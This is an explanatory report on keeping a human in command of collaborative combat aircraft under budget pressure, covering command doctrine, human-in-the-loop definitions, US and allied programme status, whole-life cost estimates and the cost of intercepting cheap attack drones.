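# Keeping a human in command of military aircraft under budget pressure

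## What human command of a military aircraft means

Human command of a military aircraft means that a named person has the authority to set its task and limits and to stop it, and is responsible for the result. For most of the history of air combat, that person also flew the aircraft from the cockpit, so there was little reason to distinguish commanding from flying. Uncrewed aircraft separate these roles. A crew in a ground station can fly one over a data link from another continent. A newer class of uncrewed jet flies itself and takes tasks from a person, usually the pilot of a crewed fighter. The US Air Force calls these jets collaborative combat aircraft (CCA).

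The main reason for wanting Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCAs) is to save money. The US Air Force's fleet has shrunk since the 1990s partly because military aircraft are expensive to develop, buy and run, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Air Force Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA)* (2025). Air Force officials expect a CCA to cost roughly a third as much as a crewed fighter. They also say that human pilots will direct CCAs, and what that means depends on distinctions that predate these aircraft.

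### Command and control

The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-0.1, Command and Control* (2025) defines command as the authority and responsibility to lead an organisation to accomplish a mission, and control as the authority to employ forces for that mission. The Royal Australian Air Force makes a similar distinction. A commander has command over subordinates by rank or assignment, and may have control over some of the activities of units that normally answer to someone else. Control is a kind of authority in both countries, but the American publication warns that airmen use the word loosely. People say that the crew of an airborne radar aircraft "controls" the fighters it directs towards a target, although the doctrinal name for this work is battle management.

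Pilots and engineers use "control" in a plainer sense, to mean whatever moves the aircraft, whether a hand on the stick, a signal from a ground station or an autopilot. This is the useful sense for comparing crewed and uncrewed aircraft, because a machine can take over this kind of control completely. Command still requires a person, because it includes answering for the result.

The aircraft commander, or pilot in command, is the person who answers for a single aircraft. The U.S. Air Force's *General Flight Rules* (2015) makes the pilot in command, regardless of rank, responsible for the aircraft's operation and the final authority on how it is operated. *Aircraft Commander* (Bordenave, 2024) lists three duties for US transport crews: accomplishing the mission safely, operating the aircraft and looking after the welfare of everyone on board. Britain's military regulation, *Aircraft Commanders*,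 makes the commander "entirely responsible" for the safety of the aircraft while they have custody of it. The commander may tell a superior officer to sit down and fasten a seat belt.

These rules also apply to uncrewed aircraft. A British aircraft commander can order a senior officer out of the remote pilot station on the same grounds. In the United States, the larger classes of uncrewed aircraft are flown under the same U.S. Air Force flight manual as crewed ones. Under a U.S. Air Force manual, even a target drone has a remote pilot in command, call sign "X-Ray", and a separate remote operator, "Yankee", who assists.

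Pilots also serve under commanders. American doctrine favours decentralised execution, in which subordinates act on a superior's authority and may change their tasks to achieve what the superior intended. The superior remains responsible and keeps the right to change the mission's purpose. This lets one commander direct hundreds of aircraft without thinking about each one. But the U.S. Air Force has in mind subordinates who are commanders themselves, people who understand the superior's intent and answer for their own share of the work. Software that carries out a task takes on none of the responsibility, which stays entirely with whoever assigned the task.

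### One patrol, flown three ways

The difference is clearest in defensive counter-air, which covers operations to detect, identify and stop aircraft, missiles and drones that attack one's own side. The Royal Australian Air Force adds that these missions normally take place over or near friendly territory. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-01, Counterair Operations* (2019) includes surface-to-air missiles, guns and jamming, as well as passive measures such as camouflage, hardened shelters and dispersal. A fighter patrol is only one part of such a defence, but it is demanding for the person in charge because the attacker chooses when to strike and the sky near home is full of aircraft that nobody should shoot at.

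Suppose a patrol is guarding an air base and radar picks up an unidentified aircraft heading towards the base. Someone has to identify it and decide whether to intercept it and whether to fire.

When a fighter has a pilot on board, the pilot does nearly everything. The headquarters that runs the air defence gives the pilot the task and the rules for using weapons, and a radar crew reports the contact by radio. The pilot turns towards the contact, reads the fighter's own sensors, tries to identify it and, if the rules allow, shoots. Flying takes effort, but years of training have made much of it habit, and the pilot has only one aircraft to manage.

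A fighter flown from a ground station is a remotely piloted aircraft, like the MQ-9 Reaper. The pilot's formal position hardly changes, but the pilot now gets all information through sensors and a data link, with some delay. If the link drops, a condition known as lost link, the pilot can neither steer nor fire. Remote piloting takes the pilot out of danger but does little to reduce the number of people needed, because every aircraft in the air still occupies a crew.

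A pilot can also command aircraft that fly themselves, without touching their flight controls. Engineers call this supervisory control. The pilot flies a fighter in the middle of the patrol area and gives two CCA their tasks: hold the northern and southern ends, search these sectors, stay on this side of the border, and do not fire without permission. Mission autonomy, the software that decides how an aircraft carries out its task, handles heading, speed, spacing and where the radar points. When the unknown contact appears in the north, the pilot tells the nearer CCA to close in and identify it, watches what happens, and steps in if something looks wrong.

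The U.S. Air Force's *Collaborative Combat Aircraft*, a set of briefing slides from 2026, similarly contrasts direct control, as with remotely piloted aircraft, with "intent-based commands and monitoring". It describes CCA as "battle managed" in teams, not "flown". The slides also divide the work by role. Maintenance staff launch the aircraft, air traffic control or the autonomy software handles it around the airfield, command centres track the whole fleet, and several types of aircraft can give it tactical orders. One CCA could therefore take instructions from a series of people in a single flight, whereas a crewed fighter would have the same pilot throughout. The British notion of custody seems to fit this arrangement well. If responsibility goes with custody, every handover needs a clear moment when responsibility for the aircraft passes from one person to the next.

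Older doctrine partly supports leaving the details to the aircraft on the spot. In 2019 the U.S. Air Force judged that directing missions from outside the cockpit was seldom, if ever, appropriate for counterair work. It was warning senior commanders against using modern communications to run missions from headquarters. But it assumed that a trained person in the cockpit would make the local decisions, and a CCA has no such person.

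### In the loop and on the loop

Further terms describe a person's part in using weapons, as distinct from flying. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains how the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons defines them. With a human in the loop, a weapon engages only the targets, or groups of targets, that an operator has selected. With a human on the loop, an operator-supervised weapon selects and engages targets itself while the operator watches and can halt it. The human is out of the loop when the weapon, once activated, needs no further action from anyone.

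These definitions depend on who picks the target and have little to do with how sophisticated the machine is. A "fire and forget" missile guides itself after launch, but it counts as having a human in the loop because a person chose its target. Similarly, a CCA could take off, cross the patrol area and track the intruder without any help, and the human would still be in the loop if the pilot selected that intruder before the missile was launched. If the CCA instead fired unless the pilot objected, the human would be on the loop.

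For the pilot, the practical difference between being in the loop and on the loop is what happens when they are too busy to respond. With the pilot in the loop, the aircraft doesn't fire and an attacker may get through, whereas with the pilot on the loop, it fires anyway, perhaps at an airliner.

Neither label measures how much thinking went into the decision. A pilot who approves each proposed target a second after it appears on screen is in the loop by definition. US policy asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which the Congressional Research Service points out concerns a person's decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon and does not require manual control of it. Such decisions take time and a reasonable understanding of the situation.

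### What each added aircraft brings with it

Extra aircraft can improve that idea. Two CCA spread across a patrol area give the pilot sensors where the fighter is not, and may identify an intruder long before the fighter could. But the same pilot receives all their readings, along with each CCA's position, remaining fuel and weapons, link status and what its software is about to do. A human wingman keeps track of most of this and radios only what the leader needs, whereas designers have to decide in advance what a CCA will report to the leader.

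Sensor fusion, which combines the readings of several sensors into one picture of what is where, takes some of the load off the pilot. If three aircraft detect the same intruder, the pilot should see one symbol on the display. When fusion fails, the pilot may see three intruders, or two aircraft merged into one, and may not be able to detect the mistake from the display alone. An added aircraft can therefore raise situation awareness, which is knowledge of what is around you, what it means and what it will do next. But it can also raise workload, the share of a person's mental capacity that a task takes up, and past some point the workload reduces awareness. The House Armed Services Committee told the Air Force to brief it on the interfaces through which people will direct CCA, according to the Congressional Research Service.

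### Where the programmes stand

The American programme is the largest with published plans. It moved from prototypes to production on 17 June 2026, when the Air Force awarded production contracts for two designs, the General Atomics FQ-42 and the Anduril FQ-44. In the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*, Secretary Troy Meink said the aim was more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade, when the service also plans to have its first operational CCA. In September Meink raised the target to "at least 500" in service by 2032, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force plans to field 500 CCA drones by 2032* (2026). Trevithick (2026) noted in *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032* that this was a step up from recent plans. It would mean more than tripling the planned end-of-decade fleet in about two years.

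The long-term figure of about 1,000 CCA comes from a 2023 planning assumption, when an Air Force official described pairing two CCA with each of some 500 advanced fighters. The service wants 1,509 combat-coded fighters (those assigned to fighting units) by 2035, according to Scanlon (2026) in *US Air Force outlines the fighter fleet it needs by 2035*. Five hundred CCA would be one for every three of these fighters, so most fighter pilots would have no CCA to command, while those who did might have two or more.

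Both designs have fired a missile, the FQ-44 in July 2026 and the FQ-42 in November. The targets were digital (DefenseScoop, *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics*, 2026), so the shots tested the release of a weapon more than the interception of a real aircraft. Both types are due to take part in the Emerald Flag exercise in December 2026, but the Air Force has promised only "limited details" about it. Up to six designs could go forward in the programme's second increment, whose concept phase may end by May 2027 (Novelly, *Up to six designs could move ahead*, 2026).

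The Air Force has ordered the aircraft before choosing the software that will turn a pilot's orders into flight. It buys the software separately, from a pool of six companies, and three of these (Anduril, Collins Aerospace and Shield AI) are competing to become the main supplier. The service intends to choose one by summer 2027. The winner's software must by then be good enough for initial operations, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*. A common government-owned architecture should let the Air Force move software between aircraft types and replace it quickly. This is good for competition, but a pilot who has learned how one version behaves may have to learn again after an update.

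Other countries have comparable aircraft. Australia's MQ-28A Ghost Bat, which Boeing developed with the Royal Australian Air Force, shot down a target drone with an air-to-air missile in December 2025. The Australian government announced an order for six operational aircraft the same month. Airbus announced in 2025 that it would put its own mission system into an American airframe, the Kratos Valkyrie, and offer the aircraft to the German air force for service by 2029. The German company Helsing is developing its own jet, the CA-1 Europa. China paraded several types of uncrewed combat jet through Beijing in September 2025 but has published little about how many it has, how ready they are or who would command them.

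### Fewer people, and one who answers

American officials most often mention savings on the aircraft itself. A CCA costs less to buy than a fighter, and it should fly less in peacetime because people can train with it virtually. Pairing two CCA with one fighter also saves on people, because the force gains two aircraft without adding pilots. An air force that gave every CCA a full-time commander would keep the cheaper airframe but lose much of the saving on people, and would have something close to a fleet of remotely piloted fighters. Giving one pilot four or six CCA would save more, but that pilot would give less attention to each decision.

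However, a person can be properly accountable for a decision only if they had time to make it. When an aircraft commander cannot effectively supervise the aircraft, the remedy in the British regulation is to delegate to another suitably qualified person, in the air or on the ground. In a CCA force, someone must be ready to take over whenever the pilot has too much to attend to, and the air force has to recruit, train and pay that person even if they are never needed. It is cheaper to let the aircraft continue with less supervision while the pilot remains responsible for what it does.

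## Estimating what an uncrewed wingman saves over its whole life

An air force can run short of money even in a year of record defence spending. For fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, the Trump administration requested $1.5 trillion for defence, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force wants almost $1B to buy first CCA drones in 2027*. About $1.15 trillion would come through the annual budget and $350 billion through reconciliation, a separate bill that provides one-time funding. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* describes the committee's version of the annual budget as the largest in US history after inflation.

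Little of the increase goes to the Air Force's account for buying aircraft, which would grow by 1.67%, to $30.64 billion, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Wants Nearly $1 Billion to Start Buying CCAs in 2027*. CCA are the largest new item in the account, which has room for them mainly because B-21 bomber spending would fall from $6.47 billion to $2.23 billion. The Air Force is also asking for more than $5 billion for its next crewed fighter, the F-47, an increase of $1.5 billion, according to Defense Daily's *USAF Requests $5 Billion for F-47 In FY ’27, $1.5 Billion Increase*.

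Each generation of jet fighter has cost more than the last. In the 1980s the aerospace executive Norman Augustine extended the trend and joked that by 2054 the whole US defence budget would buy a single aircraft. The trend has since slowed but not stopped. *Ready Player None* (Sharp, 2025), a study for the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), a Washington think tank, uses a cost of $110 million for an F-35A and $276 million for the crewed fighter that will follow it.

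Sharp also compared the Air Force's purchasing plans with its likely budget. In 2033, on Sharp's assumptions, it would buy ten B-21s, 48 F-35As and 20 of the new fighters for about $18.5 billion, but would have $14.3 billion for all new aircraft. Buying 150 CCA a year at $23 million each would add $3.5 billion. The shortfall therefore exists even without CCA, and buying them would reduce it only if the Air Force bought fewer of something else.

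### The cost of keeping fighters ready

Buying the aircraft is the smaller part of its lifetime cost. *Weapon System Sustainment* (2026), from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, reports that operating and support costs have historically made up about 70% of what a US weapon system costs over its life. These costs cover people, fuel, parts, repair and upgrades.

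The F-35 is the most expensive example. GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) puts the cost of sustaining the American fleet until 2088 at $1.6 trillion. Between fiscal 2021 and 2025, the fleet grew from about 450 aircraft to more than 800, but its mission capable rate, the share of time an aircraft can fly at least one of its missions, fell from 67% to 44%. Multiplying fleet size by this rate gives roughly 300 aircraft able to fly a mission on a given day in 2021 and 350 in 2025, a gain of about 50 from 350 additional fighters. The share of time an aircraft could perform all its missions fell from 38% to 25%.

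The office that runs the F-35 programme says its own priorities were to blame, because it and the services bought aircraft first and put off building the depots and stocks of parts to repair them. The office now estimates that the services need $13.7 billion more than they had planned through 2031, over half of it for spare parts and repair materials. Air Force officials told GAO that the 2025 figures were also poor because the programme had accepted new aircraft whose software was late, which left them unable to fly missions. The same could happen with CCA, which the Air Force has ordered before choosing their mission software.

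Britain also flies the F-35, and the estimated cost of its programme depends heavily on what is counted. The Ministry of Defence put the whole-life cost at about £57 billion. In July 2025 the National Audit Office, which audits British government spending, put it at about £71 billion. The second figure is a quarter higher because it includes personnel, fuel and infrastructure, which the ministry had left out.

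### The request for CCA and the price behind it

The Air Force asked for $996.5 million to buy CCA in fiscal 2027, its first request for money to buy them in quantity. Published totals for the programme differ. Air & Space Forces Magazine adds $1.37 billion for research and development, for a total of $2.37 billion. This omits $150 million in the same budget documents for parts that the Air Force must order early for the 2028 aircraft, which brings the request to about $2.52 billion. DefenseScoop puts research and development slightly lower, at almost $1.3 billion, which would make the total, including those parts, about $2.45 billion.

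Congress has so far changed little. The House Appropriations Committee approved $977 million to buy CCA, 2% less than the request. On 8 December the House and Senate each released a version of the annual defence policy bill, with a total of $1.141 trillion, according to Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026). That bill authorises spending, but a separate appropriations act must provide the money.

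The source of the money has changed more than the amount. In fiscal 2026 the programme received $677 million through reconciliation and only $151 million through the annual budget, Defense Daily reported. All of the 2027 purchase money is in the annual request. Annual funding is better for a fleet that will need a decade of maintenance, because a one-time bill can pay for the aircraft but not for their upkeep years later. The Senate Appropriations Committee made a similar complaint about the defence budget as a whole, saying that programmes in need of steady funding should not depend on single infusions of cash.

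The Air Force has not published a unit price. Frank Kendall, who started the programme as Air Force Secretary, hoped for about $30 million or less. In March 2026 Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who manages the service's fighter programmes, said it was "doing much better than that". Air & Space Forces Magazine estimated that the 2027 money would buy about 40 aircraft at just under $25 million each. Sharp told DefenseScoop that 30 was more likely, because the first aircraft off a production line usually cost more than later ones. The average would then be closer to $33 million. Part of the money pays for initial spare parts, so dividing the budget by the number of aircraft overstates the price of the airframe.

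### How a $9 million aircraft becomes a $35 billion fleet

Sharp's is the most detailed public estimate of what CCA will cost over their lives. It includes the cost of developing the aircraft, buying them, and operating and supporting them. Sharp assumed a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, ten years of service for each, and one projection of development spending throughout. Sharp then varied the unit price ($9 million, $23 million or $37 million) and the ratio of acquisition cost (development and purchase together) to operating and support cost (60:40 or 40:60).

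A thousand of the cheapest aircraft, at $9 million each, cost $9 billion before development. The Air Force planned to raise annual development spending from $392 million in 2024 to $3.1 billion in 2029, and Sharp assumed it would then fall back to its 2024 level by 2032. Sharp's published totals imply about $12.5 billion for development over the whole period. Acquisition therefore costs about $21.5 billion, more than half of it for designing the aircraft and writing its software.

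The ratio supplies the rest. If acquisition is 60% of the lifetime cost, the total is $21.5 billion divided by 0.6, or about $36 billion, of which $14 billion is for operation and support. If acquisition is only 40%, the total is $21.5 billion divided by 0.4, or about $54 billion, with $32 billion for operation and support. These match the range of $35–55 billion that Sharp gives, in 2024 dollars. In general:

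whole-life cost = (development + number of aircraft × unit price) ÷ acquisition's share of the total

The table applies this formula to all six cases, with development at $12.5 billion.

| Unit price | Buying 1,000 aircraft | Purchase plus development | Whole life at 60:40 | Whole life at 40:60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $9 million | $9 billion | $21.5 billion | $36 billion | $54 billion |
| $23 million | $23 billion | $35.5 billion | $59 billion | $89 billion |
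| $37 million | $37 billion | $49.5 billion | $83 billion | $124 billion |

Cutting the price by three-quarters, from $37 million to $9 million, lowers the whole-life cost by a little over half. Development costs the same regardless of the aircraft's price.

The model may still be too generous to the cheaper aircraft, because it treats operating costs as a fixed ratio of acquisition costs. This makes a $9 million aircraft much cheaper to run than a $37 million one. In practice, both need someone to fuel them, load their missiles and inspect their engines, and the cheaper aircraft may break down more often. The Air Force also expects to save money by leaving CCA on the ground for much of peacetime, but the model can't be used to check this because it has no separate entry for flying hours.

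The ratios come from a six-question paper survey that CSBA gave to 38 experts from the Pentagon, industry and think tanks in January 2025. CSBA ran the survey because, as far as Sharp knew, the Air Force had released no estimate of operating and support costs, and people in the industry had trouble getting one. The most common answer was 60:40, but answers generally ranged from there to 33:67. The experts also disagreed about service life. Most chose either six to ten years or 11 to 20, and ten years was roughly the middle.

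These are informed guesses about an aircraft that no one had yet operated. Sharp's expensive case assumed that acquisition would make up 40% of the lifetime cost, and operation and support 60%. If operation and support made up 67%, the fleet of $9 million aircraft would cost about $65 billion. At GAO's historical average of 70%, it would cost about $72 billion. That average includes ships and vehicles that serve for decades, so operation and support should be a smaller share for an aircraft that flies little and retires after ten years, although the F-35 has done worse than its planners expected.

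Sharp also assumed that every aircraft would survive for its full ten years, which leaves out losses in training and combat. If the Air Force lost 2% of the fleet each year in accidents, keeping 1,000 aircraft in service for ten years would take 200 replacements, costing $4.6 billion at $23 million each. In a war, it could lose that many much faster. An estimate with no losses also leaves out one of the Air Force's main reasons for buying CCA, which is that it can risk losing them.

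Price also affects how many aircraft there are to command. Sharp calculates that $13 billion could buy 200 CCA that are hard to shoot down, at $65 million each, or 1,300 simpler ones at $10 million each. The larger fleet has more than six times as many aircraft to launch, repair and supervise, and its purchase price doesn't cover the people needed for that work.

### The saving compared with an F-35

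The CCA is still cheaper than a crewed fighter. Sharp found that even the most expensive of the six cases came to 9% of the lifetime cost of the American F-35 programme. If that case costs $124 billion, the F-35 programme costs about $1.4 trillion in 2024 dollars. (GAO's larger figure of $1.6 trillion covers sustainment alone, but includes decades of future inflation.) Spread over roughly 2,500 aircraft, the programme's cost in 2024 dollars is about $550 million per F-35.

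An F-35 should last much longer than a CCA, however. If it serves for 30 years, it costs about $18 million a year. A CCA bought for $23 million costs $59–89 million over ten years, or $6–9 million a year. On these figures, a CCA costs about a fifth as much as an F-35A to buy, but between a third and a half as much per year of service. The comparison is rough, and an F-35 that lasted 40 years would cost less per year. But an air force that budgets for CCA from the unit price alone will probably save much less than it expects.

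Better figures may be slow to arrive. Until December 2025, the law required the services to review each major weapon's support costs within five years of its entering service and to tell Congress if those costs had grown sharply. GAO reported that the reviews from fiscal 2023 and 2024 found such growth in 14 of 36 systems, all of them Army or Navy systems. Congress has since dropped the requirement to include this cost information. Even under the old rule, the first review might not have come until the earliest CCA were halfway through a ten-year life.

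### The people a unit price leaves out

The Pentagon's cost-estimating guide divides operating and support costs into five categories: people in the operating units, their fuel and materials, maintenance, support from other organisations, and improvements to hardware and software. People do most of the work in at least four of these, but the guide labels only the first as personnel.

The cost of commanders is the hardest to find in the accounts. The crew of a remotely piloted aircraft belongs to that aircraft's unit and is counted in its costs. A CCA's commander is usually a fighter pilot, whose salary and training come out of the fighter's budget. A controller on the ground or in a radar aircraft would come under a third budget. A CCA can look cheap to command because other programmes pay for its commander. Costing the whole formation, including anyone on standby to relieve the pilot, would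 correct this.

The Air Force intends to disperse CCA in wartime so that China cannot destroy them all at a few large bases. In a companion study of a war over Taiwan, Sharp modelled 500 CCA with no more than 36 at any base, and the best arrangement used 14 bases. Each base would need people to fuel, arm and repair the aircraft, and they would have to be paid even on quiet days, when some would have little to do. Aircraft at a single large base could share mechanics and equipment more efficiently, but the base would be an easier target. Sharp left open whether CCA would have their own maintainers or share those of the crewed aircraft.

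The model's budget for all this is limited. For the $9 million aircraft, operation and support comes to $1.4 million to $3.2 million per aircraft per year. If one member of staff costs $150,000 a year in pay, benefits and housing, the lower figure would pay for nine people per aircraft, with almost nothing left for fuel, parts or software. Each additional post per aircraft would cost a fleet of 1,000 about $1.5 billion over ten years. Someone checking a CCA budget should therefore ask early how many people it assumes for each aircraft, and where they will come from.

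Fighter pilots and maintainers need training for as long as the aircraft are in service. Pilots have to learn how a CCA will respond to an order, and practise for the times when it responds differently. Simulators can replace much of the flying, but someone must build them, run them and update them to match the aircraft's software.

Software may be the largest uncertainty. Sharp expected its development and upkeep to be among the costs most likely to exceed early estimates, because nobody yet understands them well. The Air Force wants to use the same mission autonomy in other aircraft, so it also has to decide how much of the cost to assign to CCA. Engineers have to write each software change, and testers have to check that it has not broken anything that used to work, but the Pentagon has cut its testing staff. A fleet that updates its software often will need both engineers and testers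 for its whole life.

### The Lightning Bug's helicopters

The US Air Force has bought a cheap uncrewed jet before, the Ryan AQM-34 Lightning Bug, which photographed enemy territory during the Vietnam War. The Air Force cited it as a useful precedent when it began looking for low-cost designs in 2015. The Lightning Bug flew a planned route and at first came down by parachute. Too many were damaged on landing, so Ryan and the Air Force arranged for a helicopter to catch the parachuting drone in mid-air with a hook.

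Crews eventually recovered 96.7% of the drones this way, but the method needed special equipment and trained helicopter crews. By one estimate Sharp cites, it accounted for half of the Lightning Bug's total operating cost. Some missions also needed crewed escort and support aircraft. By another estimate, moving 36 Lightning Bugs to a new base took nearly as much transport capacity as moving 72 F-4 fighters, or almost twice as much per aircraft.

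Poor navigation made the drone miss its planned targets more than half the time, so the Air Force had to pay for at least two flights, on average, to photograph one target. A low price per flight can be misleading if many flights fail.

CCA will avoid the most expensive of these problems by using runways, and modern navigation is far better. The Lightning Bug is only one programme, and its technology is 60 years old, but it is still a useful warning about where costs turn up. The drone's price did not include the helicopter crews because, when the Air Force bought it, nobody knew they would be needed.

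### Whether uncrewed aircraft save people

The strongest argument that CCA reduce the need for personnel concerns pilots, who are expensive and scarce. In 2019 the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that does much of its work for the Pentagon, estimated that training one pilot to a basic standard cost $5.6 million for the F-16 and $10.9 million for the F-22. By that estimate, training an F-22 pilot cost more than the cheapest aircraft in Sharp's model. Pilots also take years to become experienced, and airlines offer many of them better pay.

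The Air Force has struggled to find enough fighter pilots. GAO reported in 2018 that the service was 1,005 short in fiscal 2017, or 27% of its authorised positions, compared with 192 in 2006. Those figures are old, but Congress still worries about keeping pilots. The Senate Armed Services Committee's policy bill for fiscal 2027 would raise the maximum bonuses and incentive pay for aircrew. An aircraft that needs no pilot of its own would let the Air Force expand without first solving this problem.

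A pilot who commands two CCA is still a fighter pilot, and probably has to be a good one. With CCA, the Air Force needs fewer pilots per aircraft but depends more on the pilots it has. A squadron short of experienced pilots may have nobody suitable to command its CCA.

The total cost and number of people depend on what the CCA replace. One F-35 costs about $18 million a year on the earlier figures, and adding two CCA at $23 million each brings this to $30–36 million a year. Three F-35s would cost about $55 million a year. If the mixed formation can do the work of three fighters, it saves between a third and nearly a half, and the Air Force trains pilots for one cockpit instead of three. If the two CCA simply join a fighter that the Air Force would have bought anyway, the formation costs about 1.7 to 2 times as much as the fighter alone, and the Air Force needs the same number of pilots but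 more maintainers, trainers and software engineers.

Current plans look more like the second case. The Air Force describes CCA as an addition to its crewed aircraft, and it is buying more fighters as well. Its 2027 request raises the number of F-35s from 24 to 38 and of F-15EXs from 22 to 24, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Sharp asked whether the Air Force would need more personnel overall if CCA replaced no crewed aircraft and could not share their staff. Under those conditions it almost certainly would, unless it took people from somewhere else. The Air Force can still argue that CCA adds more combat power per additional person than another fighter would, and this may well be true, but it doesn't mean that the force will need fewer people.

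Budget pressure could still lead the Air Force to replace crewed fighters with CCA. If CCA make each fighter more effective and more likely to survive, Sharp expects some people to argue that the Air Force needs fewer fighters. A smaller fighter fleet would save money on pilots and on the aircraft that cost most to run. It would also leave fewer cockpits from which to command the CCA, so either each pilot would have to direct more of them or the Air Force would have to pay for commanders elsewhere.

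## Choosing affordable defences against drones and missiles

An air force also has to pay for the weapons its aircraft fire, and in air defence these often cost far more than the flight. Cheap attack drones have made this problem much worse. The best known is the Shahed-136, an Iranian propeller drone that flies to its target and explodes. Russia makes its own version, as well as the Gerbera, a related drone made of plywood and foam that is often used as a decoy.

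*Drone Saturation*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes how Russia sends these drones in nightly attacks to overwhelm Ukraine's defences with more targets than they can handle at once. The attacks also use up defensive missiles that are slow to replace. Someone has to decide what each new contact is, even if it turns out to be a plywood decoy.

### What each weapon costs

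Outside estimates of a Shahed's price range from $20,000 to $80,000. CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes* uses $35,000, halfway between the lowest estimate and the more common $50,000. Phenomenal World (2026) criticised this method as unscientific, and the true price could easily be 50% higher. Even then, a Shahed would be far cheaper than any missile a fighter carries.

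American missile prices are easier to work out because the budget gives both the money and the quantity. For fiscal 2027, the Department of Defense (2026) requested $594 million for 954 short-range AIM-9X missiles, or about $623,000 each, and $2.87 billion for 1,811 medium-range AMRAAMs, or about $1.58 million each. Both averages are higher than the round figures of $500,000 and $1 million in *F-16 Fighting Falcon*, an article from the 20th Fighter Wing, an American F-16 unit. The PAC-3 MSE, the Patriot system's newest ground-launched interceptor, averages $4.36 million.

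A guided rocket is much cheaper. The American one is an old unguided rocket with a laser-guidance kit, and the fighter wing says the latest air-to-air version costs about $40,000. FlightGlobal reported a $1.7 billion contract for up to 55,000 guided rockets, or about $31,000 each.

Ukraine's interceptor drones, small uncrewed aircraft that chase down other drones, cost only $1,500 to $2,500, according to ThePricer's *How Much Does a Shahed Drone Cost?* This is the least reliable of the prices because it comes from a consumer website. The same article notes that an engagement requires more than the interceptor.

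The Department of Defense's *FY 2026 Reimbursable Rates* lists what one part of the department charges another to fly an aircraft for an hour. The rate is $14,818 for an F-16C, $18,600 for an F-35A and $830 for an Air Force MQ-9 Reaper. The Navy charges $6,575 for the same model of Reaper, so the $830 figure needs some caution. The rates cover operation and maintenance, but not the crew's pay or the cost of buying the aircraft.

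### Working out the cost of an interception

The prices fit into a simple formula:

cost per interception = weapon price × shots per kill + flight-hour cost × hours flown per kill

Suppose every kill takes two shots and, for aircraft that return to base, two hours of flying. The interceptor drone destroys itself, so it has no separate flying cost.

| Interceptor | Two shots | Two hours of flying | Cost per interception |
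|---|---|---|---|
| F-16 with AMRAAM | $3.16 million | $30,000 | $3.19 million |
| F-16 with AIM-9X | $1.25 million | $30,000 | $1.27 million |
| F-16 with guided rockets | $80,000 | $30,000 | $110,000 |
| MQ-9 with guided rockets | $80,000 | $2,000 | $82,000 |
| Interceptor drone at $2,000 | $4,000 | none | $4,000 |

Only the interceptor drone costs less than a $35,000 Shahed. An F-16 interception would cost $55,000 even if the pilot hit with the first rocket after an hour in the air.

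Flying accounts for less than 1% of the cost of an interception with AMRAAMs. A CCA that fired the same missile would therefore save less than 1% per interception, even if it cost nothing to fly. It could still be worth having for the extra missiles it carries, but an air force that wants cheaper interceptions should first switch to a cheaper weapon.

When fighters carry cheap weapons, keeping them in the air to wait for drones costs more than the weapons. Flying two F-16s around the clock costs about $711,000 a day, however many drones they shoot down. If they shoot down ten, the flying alone costs about $71,000 per drone. Good warning from ground radar would let the fighters wait on the runway and might save more than a further cut in the price of rockets.

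The rocket also lets a fighter keep fighting for longer. An F-16 with missiles can engage about six targets in one flight, according to the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media, whereas the American wing's new loadout is 42 rockets and four missiles. The wing says pilots have used the rockets dozens of times against drones in the Red Sea. Some F-15E crews tried to bring down Iranian drones with laser-guided bombs before they had the rockets, one of the officers involved told the defence news site TWZ.

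### What the drone would have hit

Comparing the price of a missile with the price of a drone can be misleading. An article from the Modern War Institute, at the US Army's academy at West Point, argues that reliability matters most in air defence because a single failure can have strategic consequences. It also argues that only the expensive interceptors can be relied on to stop the most dangerous weapons. A defender who refuses to fire a $1 million missile at a $35,000 drone saves no money overall if the drone destroys a power station.

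On this view, the value of an interception is the damage it prevents:

net saving = chance that the drone would hit × damage if it did − cost per interception

Suppose a Shahed has a 50% chance of doing $5 million of damage to a substation, so stopping it is worth $2.5 million on average. An AIM-9X interception costs $1.27 million, for a net saving of about $1.2 million, while guided rockets save $2.4 million. Using AMRAAMs costs about $700,000 more than the expected damage. If the drone is heading for a parked F-35A worth $110 million, even AMRAAMs are worth using as long as the drone has at least a 3% chance of destroying the jet.

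The objection is therefore correct about whether to shoot. It matters less for the choice of weapon, because any weapon that stops the drone prevents the same damage, so the defender still gains by using the cheapest one that works. Several cheap weapons can stop a propeller drone, though there may be none that can stop a ballistic missile.

Decoys also lower the average value of an interception. If 60% of the drones heading for the substation are harmless and the defender cannot tell which, that value falls from $2.5 million to $1 million, which no longer justifies the price of an AIM-9X. A sensor or operator able to identify the decoys is then worth a good deal of money.

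The formula also assumes that the defender can always buy another missile. In the last full week of November 2026, Russia launched 1,126 jet-powered Shaheds at Ukraine, according to h.ua's *Українські сили оборони знешкодили 83% російських БпЛА за тиждень 22–28 листопада* (2026). That is more than the number of AIM-9Xs the United States plans to buy for itself in fiscal 2027. The planned AMRAAM purchase is larger, at 1,811 missiles, but 1,667 of them depend on the one-time reconciliation bill, and the annual budget would pay for only 144. A missile fired at a drone may not be available when a cruise missile arrives, so in a long war its price understates what the defender loses by firing it.

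### Thirty drones over Poland

NATO's air forces experienced this on a small scale on the night of 9–10 September 2025, when Russian drones, most of them unarmed, crossed into Poland. Polish authorities first counted 19 airspace violations, AP reported, and later raised the figure to 21. Prosecutors eventually established that more than 30 drones had come down in 27 places, according to Rzeczpospolita's *30 dronów wleciało do Polski we wrześniu 2025 r. Kto kierował nalotem?* (2026).

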